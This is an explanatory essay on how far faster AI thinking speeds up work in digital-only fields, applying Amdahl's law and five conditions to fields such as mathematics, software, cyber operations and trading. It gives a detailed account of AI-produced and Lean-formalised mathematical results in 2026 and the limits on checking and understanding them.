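# Digital-only domains where faster cognition converts directly into advantage

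## When does faster thinking give a faster result?

A digital-only domain is a field of work whose inputs, steps and results all exist inside computers. Pure mathematics and software development are digital-only or nearly so, unlike surgery and bridge-building. The distinction matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) because faster hardware makes a program think faster but doesn't make patients heal or concrete set faster. An AI that thought fifty times faster than a person might finish some jobs nearly fifty times faster and others barely faster.

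Faster thinking mainly speeds up *thought-bound* work, whose duration depends mostly on how long the thinking takes. It helps less with *world-bound* work, whose duration depends mostly on physical processes, experiments, deliveries or other people. A digital-only domain can be either. For example, a researcher who trains a neural network for three months works entirely on a computer but spends most of that time waiting for the training to finish.

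A very fast mind is usually called a *speed superintelligence*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a system that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a working computer model of a particular brain, on fast hardware. In a passage from the book that Milan reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulation running at 10,000 times the speed of a brain reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. These figures come from multiplying the time by the speed, so a four-hour afternoon at 10,000 times gives about four and a half years of thinking. The multiplier is the *speedup factor*, the number of times faster a mind thinks than a human doing the same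 thinking.

Large speedups are at least conceivable because electronic components are much faster than biological ones. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an excerpt from the same book, reports that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor ticks about two billion times. Brains compensate by working in parallel, but anything a brain does in under a second can use only about a hundred sequential steps, and many useful algorithms don't split into parallel parts. The ten-million-fold ratio compares components, so it doesn't imply that thinking would speed up by the same factor.

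A mind running 10,000 times faster than a human's would find the outside world very slow. In Bostrom's example, an emulation watches a friend's dropped teacup fall toward the carpet over what feels like several hours. An hour and a quarter would be closer, since a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall a metre. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, reports Bostrom's suggestion that such a mind might partly cope by being very tiny or virtual. A virtual mind working on virtual things would spend less time waiting for the outside world.

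In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Marcus Hutter (2012) imagines an agent that receives observations from an environment and acts on it. If both speed up by the same factor, they interact exactly as before, but sooner by an outside clock. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation but receives fewer of them per hour of its own time. Hutter thinks its decisions should improve, though perhaps only up to a limit.

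In theory, faster thinking helps more in digital work because compilers and proof checkers already run at machine speed, so they can keep up with a fast agent better than a greenhouse can. But a faster agent does not make its digital tools run faster, so it still has to wait ten minutes for a ten-minute test suite.

### Faster thinking, more copies, better thinking

People often group three different advantages together as speed. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates them with a better baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. Bostrom's book calls the corresponding kinds of mind speed superintelligence; *collective superintelligence*, in which many smaller intellects together far outperform any existing system; and *quality superintelligence*, in which a mind at least as fast as ours is also vastly smarter.

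A person takes decades to raise and train, whereas an operator can copy a program along with everything it has learned. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists copying and internal processing speed as separate advantages of digital minds. Copies only help, however, where the work divides into parts. A searcher who runs ten times faster finds a particular fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary searchers working side by side find it only a little sooner than one, unless they have a clever way to split the search. They also have to talk to each other, which takes time. *Superintelligence 5* infers that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, but mentions as an apparent exception that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches. A single fast mind could in principle try those approaches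 one after another, if it has them.

Genewein and colleagues also show how depth and breadth can be hard to distinguish inside a single system. More computing power can speed up "thinking" by depth, running the sequence of steps faster, or by breadth, pursuing many lines at the same time. Either could explain why an AI service answers in a minute.

Better thinking is harder to define than either of these. Hutter remarks that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster, and few people would expect a dog to learn algebra if it thought a thousand times faster. But speed and quality are hard to separate, because many algorithms, like people, give better answers when they have more time. Someone with a month to plan a project usually makes a better plan than someone with an hour. Against a fixed deadline, a faster mind of ordinary quality will therefore look like a cleverer one. A mind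 with a good strategy will also look faster, because it reaches the answer in fewer steps. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for testing AI abilities, treats processing speed as only partly cognitive because it depends on hardware and the network connection as well as on strategy and relevant knowledge.

Separating the three advantages lets us define an AI that has one and lacks another. A *human-bounded AI* is designed to keep the quality of its thinking within the human range, whatever its speed. Conjecture, an AI safety company, has proposed something similar called cognitive emulation, meaning AI that reasons in human-like, understandable steps and has bounded abilities. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) instead recommends restricting memory, clock speed or electricity to hold an AI at or below the level of an average person, but concedes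 that such a machine could match human speed and still be qualitatively superintelligent. Human-bounded AI would do the opposite, limiting the quality of thinking but not its speed.

Because extra time improves answers, that ceiling limits the steps of reasoning more than the outcome. A human-bounded AI may produce in a week what would take a person a year, but it should not produce something that a person could never reach, even if they never tired or grew old.

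### The arithmetic

Suppose a job takes one unit of time at human speed. A fraction *f* of that time is thinking, and the remaining 1 − *f* is everything else. A mind with speedup factor *s* gets through the thinking in *f*/*s*, and everything else takes as long as before. The whole job then runs faster by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, which they use to calculate how much faster a program runs when one part of it is sped up. Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has guessed that powerful AI would work roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as humans, so 50 is a reasonable value to try.

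| Share of the job that is thinking | Whole job, mind 50 times faster | Whole job, mind 500 times faster | Ceiling, however fast the mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 8.5 times | 9.8 times | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 34 times | 83 times | 100 times |

If thinking takes up 90 percent of a job, a mind fifty times faster finishes the job only 8.5 times as fast. Making that mind ten times faster again adds about 16 percent to the gain, whereas raising thinking's share of the job to 99 percent, at the same fifty-fold speed, multiplies the gain by four. In a hundred-hour job with ten hours of waiting, for example, a fifty-fold speedup shrinks the ninety hours of thinking to under two. The ten hours of waiting, which would feel like three weeks to the AI, then make up 85 percent of the time the job takes.

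Karthik Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies the same formula to whole fields. It suggests that insight and routine mathematical labour make up perhaps 90 percent of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, which would allow about a tenfold acceleration. In commercial aviation the share might be 30 percent, with the rest taken up by prototypes, physical tests, regulators, factories and the replacement of fleets. Even a perfect AI would then speed up the whole process only about 1.4 times. The percentages are guesses for the sake of argument, and the limits on acceleration are calculated from them.

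The formula also applies to an old argument about runaway progress. Hutter repeats a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, building on Ray Solomonoff. It assumes that computing speed doubles every two years of work. If AIs do the work, they think twice as fast after the first doubling, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The series adds up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite. This holds only if *f* equals 1. If faster thinking cannot speed up a tenth of the work of making a faster chip, such as building and running the factory, then no doubling takes less than a tenth of two years, a little over ten weeks. Growth would still be extremely fast, but speed would not become infinite in a finite time. Hutter, for separate reasons, also expects physical law to rule out a literal singularity.

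The formula treats *f* as fixed, but Duraisamy warns that the proportions may change as AI improves. They could move either way. A fast mind can plan the next step while the last one finishes, or think harder so that it needs fewer experiments. But it can also produce so many candidates that checking them becomes the larger part of the job. Estimates of *f* taken from human practice are therefore only a starting point.

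### What the rest of the job consists of

Two writers have tried to list what still takes time when thinking is plentiful. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei borrows an approach from economics, asking what a task needs besides intelligence and when that becomes the limit. An air force, for example, needs both planes and pilots, and one that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

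Amodei lists five factors that can keep faster thinking from producing faster results. The first is the speed of the outside world. Thinking faster doesn't make cells grow faster, and experiments often have to follow one another. The second is the need for data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. The third is intrinsic complexity, meaning that some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. The fourth is constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and trial rules, and the fifth is physical laws. Amodei expects these limits to restrict progress severely in the short run, but he expects intelligence to provide ways around many of them over time, for example by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells.

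In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory supposes that machines do nearly all computer-based scientific work better, faster and cheaper than people, and asks what science would then run short of. DeBardeleben calls this change the *scarcity inversion*. Reasoning becomes abundant, and four other things become scarce: selection (deciding which questions deserve effort), physical access to experiments and instruments, validation of what the evidence supports, and institutional choice (an accountable body deciding to act). In one imagined case, agents propose ten thousand materials for an extreme environment. Simulations cut these to forty, the programme picks six to synthesise, and the instrument schedule has room for two.

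DeBardeleben makes an exception for pure mathematics, formal methods and parts of theoretical computer science. In these fields, the problem, the candidate solutions and the decisive checks are all on a computer, and the outcome of one attempt can be used immediately in the next. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research that draws on a different body of work, similarly finds high autonomy most credible where research products are structured, executable and quick to verify. It finds high autonomy less credible where claims depend on physical experiments, delayed validation or institutional accountability.

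### Five conditions

Those limits translate into five conditions. The more fully a job meets them, the closer *f* comes to 1.

1. All the inputs are already in the machine.
2. A machine can check the attempts.
3. Trying and checking need little compute beside the thinking.
4. The result takes effect without a physical step.
5. No step waits for a person.

**Inputs.** Faster thinking gives a faster result only when the information the task needs is already available. Finding the largest prime number below a billion requires no further information, but finding out whether a bridge has rusted requires sending an inspector. This condition corresponds to Amodei's need for data and to part of DeBardeleben's physical access. DeBardeleben answers the objection that clever agents will reason their way past every bottleneck by pointing out that a model has no access to a measurement nobody has made.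 In office work, it is easy to overestimate how fully the condition is met, because the files are on the computer but the reasons behind them are not written down.

When a machine can tell good attempts from bad, a fast mind can try, fail and try again without leaving the computer. A programmer can run a new sorting routine on a million lists and learn at once whether it sorts them, but a comedian can't test a joke that way. Mathematics has the strictest version of this check in the *formal proof*, which is written so that a small computer program, such as the checker in Lean, can verify every step. This kind of checking corresponds to validation on DeBardeleben's list of scarcities. Duraisamy points out that many sciences lack any such test. In turbulence research even the goal is unclear, and it is hard to see how one would train an AI to optimise for "good science".

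A weak test is a bigger problem for a faster mind. If the test sometimes accepts wrong answers, a mind that makes attempts fifty times as fast will also find those wrong answers fifty times as fast.

**Compute** is the computing power available for running or training AI systems and for running experiments on them. Checking that a chess move is legal takes almost none. Testing a change to a climate model may take a night on a supercomputer, and thinking of the change faster doesn't shorten the run. Amodei notes that existing software infrastructure has its own pace, and that physical laws limit how densely engineers can pack transistors and how little energy a computation can use. When runs are expensive, somebody also has to decide which ones to pay for, so DeBardeleben's selection problem arises even in work done entirely on computers.

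This condition is the most likely to separate digital-only work from work limited by the speed of thinking. A field can fail to meet it even if its data centre is the only physical thing involved.

How soon faster thinking gives a result also depends on how quickly the work takes effect. A correction to a web page reaches the next reader who loads it, but a better design for a car door changes nothing until a factory retools, and most cars already on the road will keep the old door. Such steps fall under what Amodei calls the speed of the outside world, and also under physical access. How much they matter depends on what counts as part of the job. Designing the door may be thought-bound even though getting it into cars is not, and estimates of how much AI would accelerate a field often differ because some people count only the design work while others include producing and distributing the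 result.

**People.** If a report takes thirty days to write and one day to get approved, writing it fifty times faster cuts the writing to a little over half a day, and the approval becomes more than half of the total time. Amodei's constraints from humans belong in this category, as does every conversation, signature, appointment and institutional choice. DeBardeleben accepts that agents may take over much of the analysis behind a decision, but holds that authority and public legitimacy have to come from an institution. Supervision is a harder case, because a team of agents can make thousands of decisions between two human checks, and having a person review each one would use up most of the speed advantage.

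Unlike the other conditions, the fifth is often one that an organisation can choose to meet. A company can't simply decide that cells will divide faster, but it can decide to release software without a human reviewer, and it may be tempted to if a rival is moving faster.

None of the five conditions corresponds to intrinsic complexity, which limits what thinking can achieve at all. The conditions concern only how soon a result arrives once thinking can produce it. A problem may therefore meet all five and still be too hard for a mind of human quality at any speed.

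### Finishing sooner and getting ahead

A faster result is an advantage only if a rival would otherwise have got there first, or if the result is worth less after a deadline. Suppose an AI proves in a day a theorem that would have taken a mathematician a year, and nobody else was working on it. The theorem arrives 364 days early, which is a benefit but not an advantage, because no one has lost anything.

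When a task has a deadline, faster thinking helps mainly if it makes the difference between missing the deadline and meeting it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* gives the example of a self-driving car, which must recognise a hazard quickly as well as correctly. Recognising the hazard after the collision is useless, and once the car can stop comfortably in time, further speed adds little. Sandberg (2019), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, credits Örjan Ekeberg with the point that time is an unusual resource because no one can replenish it.

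Advantage over a rival depends on relative speed. Hutter's case of an agent and an environment that accelerate together applies here, with the rival as the environment. If both sides think fifty times faster, the contest runs fifty times faster and neither gains on the other. If only one side speeds up, even a modest gain can be enough. A job that is half thinking gets done only about twice as fast, but in a race for a patent or a market, finishing in half the time may win all of it. Even a job that is all thinking offers no advantage if nobody else is competing.

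The economist Robin Hanson has analyzed who would pay for speed in an imagined economy of brain emulations that rent their hardware. He expects the cost of running an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed over a very wide range, perhaps up to a million times human speed, because brains consist of many slow parts working in parallel. Within that range, an emulation that thinks twice as fast costs about twice as much per hour but about the same per thought. If it has to wait for something, though, a fast emulation wastes more money than a slow one because its more expensive hardware sits idle, unless it can move to slower hardware in the meantime.

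Hanson's analysis of the demand for speed fits the distinction between finishing sooner and getting ahead. Emulations would pay to run fast on projects that compete with others to finish first, or on projects so long that the economy would change substantially before they finished. They would also pay for speed in negotiations and arguments, where the quicker party can out-think the other. Hanson adds that factors other than thinking speed may limit how quickly a project can finish, so the projects worth speeding up are those whose duration depends mostly on thinking speed.

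Faster thinking can also reduce the need for coordination, because one fast worker can do closely connected tasks that two workers would have to keep consulting each other about. Hanson gives the example of a large, intricate piece of software, which a single very fast emulation might write in full. This is a reason to prefer a faster worker to more workers even when the work could be divided. The drawback is that one worker may suit the various tasks less well than specialists would.

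Other emulations would have little use for speed. Those that manage a physical system would run at a speed suited to that system, and those that talk often with humans would run at near human speed. Very fast minds would also find it difficult to work with distant partners, because message delays seem longer the faster a mind runs. Hanson's emulations are hypothetical and presumably know their own interests, which present AI systems do not straightforwardly have. But the reasoning depends on the costs and the tasks, and a company deciding how much to pay for a faster AI model faces much the same choice.

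### Expectations for particular fields

Mathematics should come closest to meeting all five conditions, at least for precisely stated problems and proofs that a machine can check. People are still needed when someone has to understand a proof or decide whether it was worth having. Because there are few rivals, faster thinking is more likely to speed up mathematics than to give anyone an advantage.

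Faster thinking can speed up software development, since tests run automatically and a finished program can reach users within minutes. The gain is limited because tests cover only what somebody thought to test, users' wishes are seldom all recorded digitally, and most organisations want a person to approve changes. AI research should have most of its inputs in digital form, but compute should limit its speed, since researchers can only show that a new training method works by doing training runs.

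In cyber operations, attackers and defenders always have a rival, but the fifth condition holds much better for attack than for defence. An attacker looks for an *exploit*, a method of abusing a flaw in software, and can check on a test copy whether it works. A defender needs a *patch*, a software update that removes the flaw. Writing the patch may be as quick as writing the exploit, but thousands of separate owners then have to install it, and many of them will first ask for permission.

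In trading, orders take effect at once and there are many opponents, but a trader can't make prices and news arrive sooner by thinking faster. Between arrivals, a very fast trader has no new input, like Hutter's starved agent. Persuasion can take place entirely online, but both its effect and the only real check on whether it worked happen in another person's mind. Of the digital fields covered here, persuasion should gain the least per conversation from faster thinking, though copies could hold many conversations at once.

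In a drug trial, by contrast, AI might shorten the design and the analysis, but Amodei notes that experiments on humans often take years, or decades when they measure long-term outcomes. The table lists these expectations, which evidence from each field could overturn.

| Field | Inputs in the machine | Machine can check | Little compute for trials | No physical step | No waiting for people | Rival or deadline |
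|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | Yes, for formal proofs | Mostly | Yes | Yes for proof, no for acceptance | Rarely |
| Software | Mostly; users' wishes are missing | Partly, through tests | Usually | Yes | Often fails at review | Sometimes |
| AI research | Mostly | Partly, through benchmarks | No | Yes, while existing hardware suffices | Partly | Yes, between laboratories |
| Cyber operations | Mostly; some details of the target are missing | Yes, for exploits | Usually | Mostly | Yes for attack, no for defence | Always |
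| Trading | Only as prices and news arrive | Only on past data | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Always |
| Persuasion | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes, as in elections |
| Drug trial | No | No | Mostly | No | No | Often |

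## How much has mathematics sped up, and what limits it now?

Pure mathematics comes closest to meeting the five conditions for thought-bound work, because its inputs are definitions and earlier theorems, and a computer can check any proof written out in enough detail. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect AI to advance science faster in fields where a computer can verify the results. Progress in mathematics in 2026 has been consistent with that forecast.

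### From a question to a checked proof

An AI system does this work in a loop. Someone states a problem precisely, and the AI searches for an argument, usually in ordinary mathematical language. It then rewrites the argument for a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step against axioms and earlier results. Lean either accepts each line or reports an error, and it displays "No goals" when nothing remains to prove (Kontorovich 2025, *The Shape of Math To Come*). After an error, the AI repairs the line or looks for a different argument.

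A textbook proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might call the numbers 2*m* and 2*n* and leave the rest to the reader. Lean needs the missing step, that 2*m* + 2*n* equals 2(*m* + *n*), and the rule of arithmetic behind it. Mathlib, a free library built by hundreds of contributors, supplies many such rules. People find it tedious to write out every step, so until recently they had formalised only a small part of mathematics.

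The checker matters more as proofs get longer. Kontorovich imagines an AI that gets each step right 99 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, a 1,000-step proof has only about a 0.004 percent chance of being entirely correct. The AI would have to write about 23,000 complete proofs, on average, to get a correct one, and it would have no sure way to recognise which one was correct. If Lean checks each step before the AI moves on, the AI needs only about 1,010 attempts at single steps. This comparison assumes that the AI can fix every error by trying the step again. When the whole plan is wrong, the AI needs a new one, and Lean's error messages may not reveal this.

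An AI can also test its ideas before formalising them. Anthropic's model Claude found a new result about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. It had several subagents (separate copies with their own tasks) review the proofs, look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. Anthropic reports that Claude also downloaded 54 papers to check whether the result was already known. Two of the company's mathematicians then examined the work, while Claude and another employee wrote a Lean version.

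### The pace in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that their authors had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that it was hard to tell whether the proofs were correct without expert review.

By the start of August, OpenAI had results on previously unsolved problems. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results, all on questions where the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. One sets new limits on how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions. Another disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which held that certain groups are uniquely determined by algebras built from them. People prepared the manuscripts with the model that produced the results, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each argument.

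Reports differ about what this cost. OpenAI put the price of the "total number of tokens needed" for the solutions (tokens are the short pieces of text a language model reads and writes) at about $2,000, based on what it charges outside programmers for GPT-5.6 Sol. The word "total" suggests that this covers all the solutions, or about $200 per problem. Willison (2026) read the figure as an upper limit on the cost of each solution, which would allow a total of up to $20,000. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how much it spent on problems the model failed to solve. A total of $2,000 is less than a mathematician at an American university earns in a month, though it leaves out the work on the manuscripts and the formal proofs.

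OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger collection on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results. An unreleased model produced them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 open problems. An average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to an OpenAI figure cited by DeBardeleben. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI had used as many as 10,000 agents for an earlier result, a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time.

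The three hours apply only to successes, however, and most attempts failed. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27 percent. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6 percent of the problems that OpenAI posed, so someone who needs the answer to one particular problem can't expect to have it in an afternoon. They put the cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution.

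Later in October OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Genewein and colleagues list among AI's achievements that year. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each on three variables. Trying every combination takes 2^*n* steps. The hypothesis held that every method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*, and the refutations give a method that doesn't. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that human researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

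In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis places them on its centre line. OpenAI's October collection had already excluded them from a quarter of the strip. Leech and colleagues explain that this partial result limits the error in the usual estimate of the number of primes below *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8), and the full hypothesis lowers the limit to roughly *x*^(1/2). For *x* = 10^16, the limit falls from about a hundred trillion to about a hundred million. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who had thought that nobody expected a proof of the partial result without the full one. The full proof followed the partial result within eight weeks.

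### Comparisons with human teams

Formalising known proofs allows a better comparison of speed than solving open problems, because it's hard to say how long people would have taken to solve those. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995, and in 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to write a proof in Lean. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents produced a complete Lean proof in 11 days. Anthropic reports that they wrote 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard's grant runs for five years, which is about 166 times as long. That ratio is only a rough guide, because it compares the time taken to finish a proof with the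 length of a grant.

The classification of finite simple groups has a much longer proof. Groups describe symmetry, and the theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is roughly 15,000 pages long. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the AI company Axiom Math reports that its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents that turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

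According to a Chinese newspaper report, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), fifteen people had spent six years formalising one part of the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem. An AI system called FormaTheoria formalised that theorem and three others in about seven months. One of its developers, Zhou Yuan, nevertheless said that the full classification was still a huge distance away. Axiom announced the complete proof less than eight weeks after the report appeared on 3 September 2026.

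Much of this gain came from having many agents. The Fermat agents wrote about six billion tokens in 11 days, or more than 6,000 per second. One agent writing 100 tokens a second would have needed nearly two years. Formal proof suits teamwork because Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof, marked "sorry", so one agent can use a theorem while another is still proving it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* confirms that the finished proof has no such gaps.

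Adding agents doesn't automatically speed up the work, though. In Anthropic's first attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after the company moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that kept a map of which theorems depended on which. FormaTheoria ran independent tasks in parallel, which made it 4.2 times as fast as running them one after another. But extra agents help less when results depend on one another, and FormaTheoria's longest chain of dependent results had 458 layers.

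### The degree–diameter records

A computer can check the answers to some mathematical questions without a formal proof. In the degree–diameter problem, the answer is a graph, a set of dots with lines joining some of them. A graph's degree is the largest number of lines that meet at any dot, and its diameter is the number of lines on the shortest route between the two dots farthest apart. The problem asks how many dots a graph can have for a given degree and diameter. Designers of computer networks face a similar question when each machine has only a few connections and messages should arrive in a few hops.

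Suppose the degree is 3 and the diameter is 2. A dot has at most three neighbours, and each of those has at most two further neighbours, so the graph has at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 dots. The Petersen graph has exactly ten, which settles this case. For most larger degrees and diameters, the best known graphs have far fewer dots than this kind of limit allows, and nobody knows whether bigger ones exist. Anyone who finds a bigger graph can prove that it qualifies by running a program that counts the lines at each dot and measures the distances between dots. For a graph with a few thousand dots, this takes seconds on a laptop.

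A community of researchers keeps a table of the largest known graph for each of 126 combinations of degree and diameter. DeBardeleben counted 192 record replacements in the table's log for 2026 up to 7 October, or almost five a week. They were spread across 80 of the 126 cells. Each of those 80 changed 2.4 times on average, which means many of the new records lasted only months.

DeBardeleben cautions that gaps in the log for earlier years make it hard to say how much the pace has risen, and that the timing doesn't show that AI caused the increase. The count also gives a graph with one extra dot the same weight as a graph twice the size. It doesn't separate better thinking from more computing either, since a conventional search program on a large computer can also set records. Still, the turnover shows how fast a field can move when one program proposes answers, another measures them, and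 each result can guide the next attempt.

### The race for high-rank elliptic curves

The search for elliptic curves of high rank has the same quick check, but it also shows where searching is no longer enough. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. One solution is *x* = 3, *y* = 5. The line that touches the curve at that point meets it again at *x* = 129/100, *y* = 383/1000, which is another solution in fractions. Repeating this construction gives infinitely many more. The *rank* is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite number of special ones. For this curve it is 1.

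Mathematicians have found curves of much higher rank, but only with great effort. Noam Elkies found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record did not reach 29 until 2024. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised it to at least 32, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). A computer checks the latest record by confirming that 32 listed solutions satisfy the equation and that none of them depends on the others.

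These searches relied on a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, so the AI systems extended an existing human method. They didn't answer the main question of whether ranks have an upper limit. Finding a curve of rank 40 would show only that any limit is at least 40, and failing to find one would prove nothing. Settling the question requires a general argument, and there is no quick way to test whether an unfinished argument is getting closer.

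AI can do more than search for examples. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21 percent, and describe most of the others as general proofs. The rank problem is hard for AI at present because nobody has the right idea. Faster thinking would help if the model can find that idea, but otherwise it would only produce more failed attempts.

### Choosing questions and reading statements

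Mathematicians spent decades accumulating open problems like the 4,000 that OpenAI gave its model. A faster solver uses up that stock sooner, and then somebody has to decide what to ask next. An AI can propose thousands of new questions in a day, but checking proofs in Lean doesn't show which questions are interesting. Even the Fermat project, which had a fixed goal, needed some help with priorities. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, ran the project, and his mathematical guidance was mostly occasional remarks about which theorem to do soon.

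A result's importance often becomes clear only when others use it. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. By August the company could list five papers by other researchers that built on the disproof. One proved that a certain problem is slow to solve if a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The refutation of that stronger version in October left the theorem correct, but the theorem no longer shows that the problem is slow to solve.

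Even a perfect checker can't verify that a formal statement expresses what its author meant. Kontorovich reproduces an imaginary conversation that the mathematician Timothy Gowers published in 2000. In it, a mathematician asks a computer whether every sufficiently dense set of whole numbers contains three numbers of the form *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*. The computer answers yes and suggests *d* = 0, which makes all three the same number. If someone forgot to exclude *d* = 0 in Lean, the checker would accept a trivial proof, and the person might believe that the AI had proved a deep theorem.

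People avoid this problem when they already have a statement they trust. For example, a comparison program confirmed that Claude had proved Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. New results are harder because someone has to write the statement first, and it may use objects that Mathlib doesn't yet define. A reader must then check those definitions too. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's collection matched the original problems. Some will be easy to confirm, such as the one for the zeta function, which is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition.

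The checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed a fake proof that Lean marked as correct. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Such bugs are much easier to deal with than a misread statement, because anyone can run old proofs through the repaired checker.

### Refereeing and understanding

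People have to read any proof that has no formal version. By 8 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of its 722 manuscripts because of a sign error, and Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalised the main results of 300 of the remaining 719. If an expert took a month to check each of the other 419, checking them all would take about 35 years of expert time. Leech and colleagues also counted 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for advanced mathematics.

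Kontorovich foresaw this difficulty in 2025 by imagining an AI that writes 100 papers a day, of which 99 are correct. A mathematician would have to check all 100 to find the wrong one, which might take as much work as proving the theorems. Readers can use a human author's reputation and style to judge how carefully to check a paper, but they lose those clues when a single AI writes everything in the same confident style. Kontorovich would rather have an AI that produces ten papers a year with formal proofs.

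Human refereeing was never fast or perfect either. Two months into checking Wiles's first proof, a reviewer asked a question that exposed a gap, which took a year to repair. Axiom found 34 noteworthy problems in the published classification of finite simple groups. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to take a different route from the published argument for that theorem.

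Formalisation could therefore remove much of the delay. Kontorovich worried in 2025 that formal libraries were growing more slowly than mathematics and would never catch up. A year later, the Fermat proof alone was more than five times the size of Mathlib, and the classification was over three times as long again. Buzzard expects the same methods to find and remove errors in existing papers and reduce referees' work.

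Formalising proofs could greatly shorten the total time. Suppose a mathematician takes a year to find a proof and referees take six months to check it. An AI that finds the proof in three hours cuts the total from eighteen months to about six, only a factor of three. If the AI can also formalise the proof in a week, and an expert can check the statement in a day, the total falls to about eight days, a factor of nearly 70.

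Understanding doesn't speed up in the same way. Buzzard told The Next Web that we learn nothing about mathematics from the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, since it followed a known argument for a theorem that everyone already believed. It is also too long to be useful as an explanation. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to finish it, and nearly 1,500 for the classification. Anthropic agrees that a formal proof should not replace an explanation that people can follow. OpenAI, which consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about its October release, has promised better exposition and citations in future releases. It published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders have little evidence of how the model found the others.

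AI can also write explanations, and good ones would reduce reading time. But people still need time to absorb an idea well enough to use it. More than three dozen mathematicians described the October release to The Verge in words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal".

Whether this slows mathematics down depends on whether people have to understand one theorem before work on the next can begin. AI systems don't have to wait for people to catch up. Four other papers in the October collection already cite the result on the zeta function. Another paper, 62 pages long, addresses whether any algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. It relies on two further results from the collection, neither of which anyone had confirmed as of 10 October.

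## What slows software and AI research, which also happen on computers?

Programmers and AI researchers, like mathematicians, do nearly all of their work on computers. But a program has to suit its users as well as pass its tests, and a new way of training AI has to work when someone tries it. Checking these things takes time that faster thinking doesn't eliminate. The delays in software come mostly from people, and those in AI research mostly from experiments that occupy expensive hardware.

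### How a code change reaches its users

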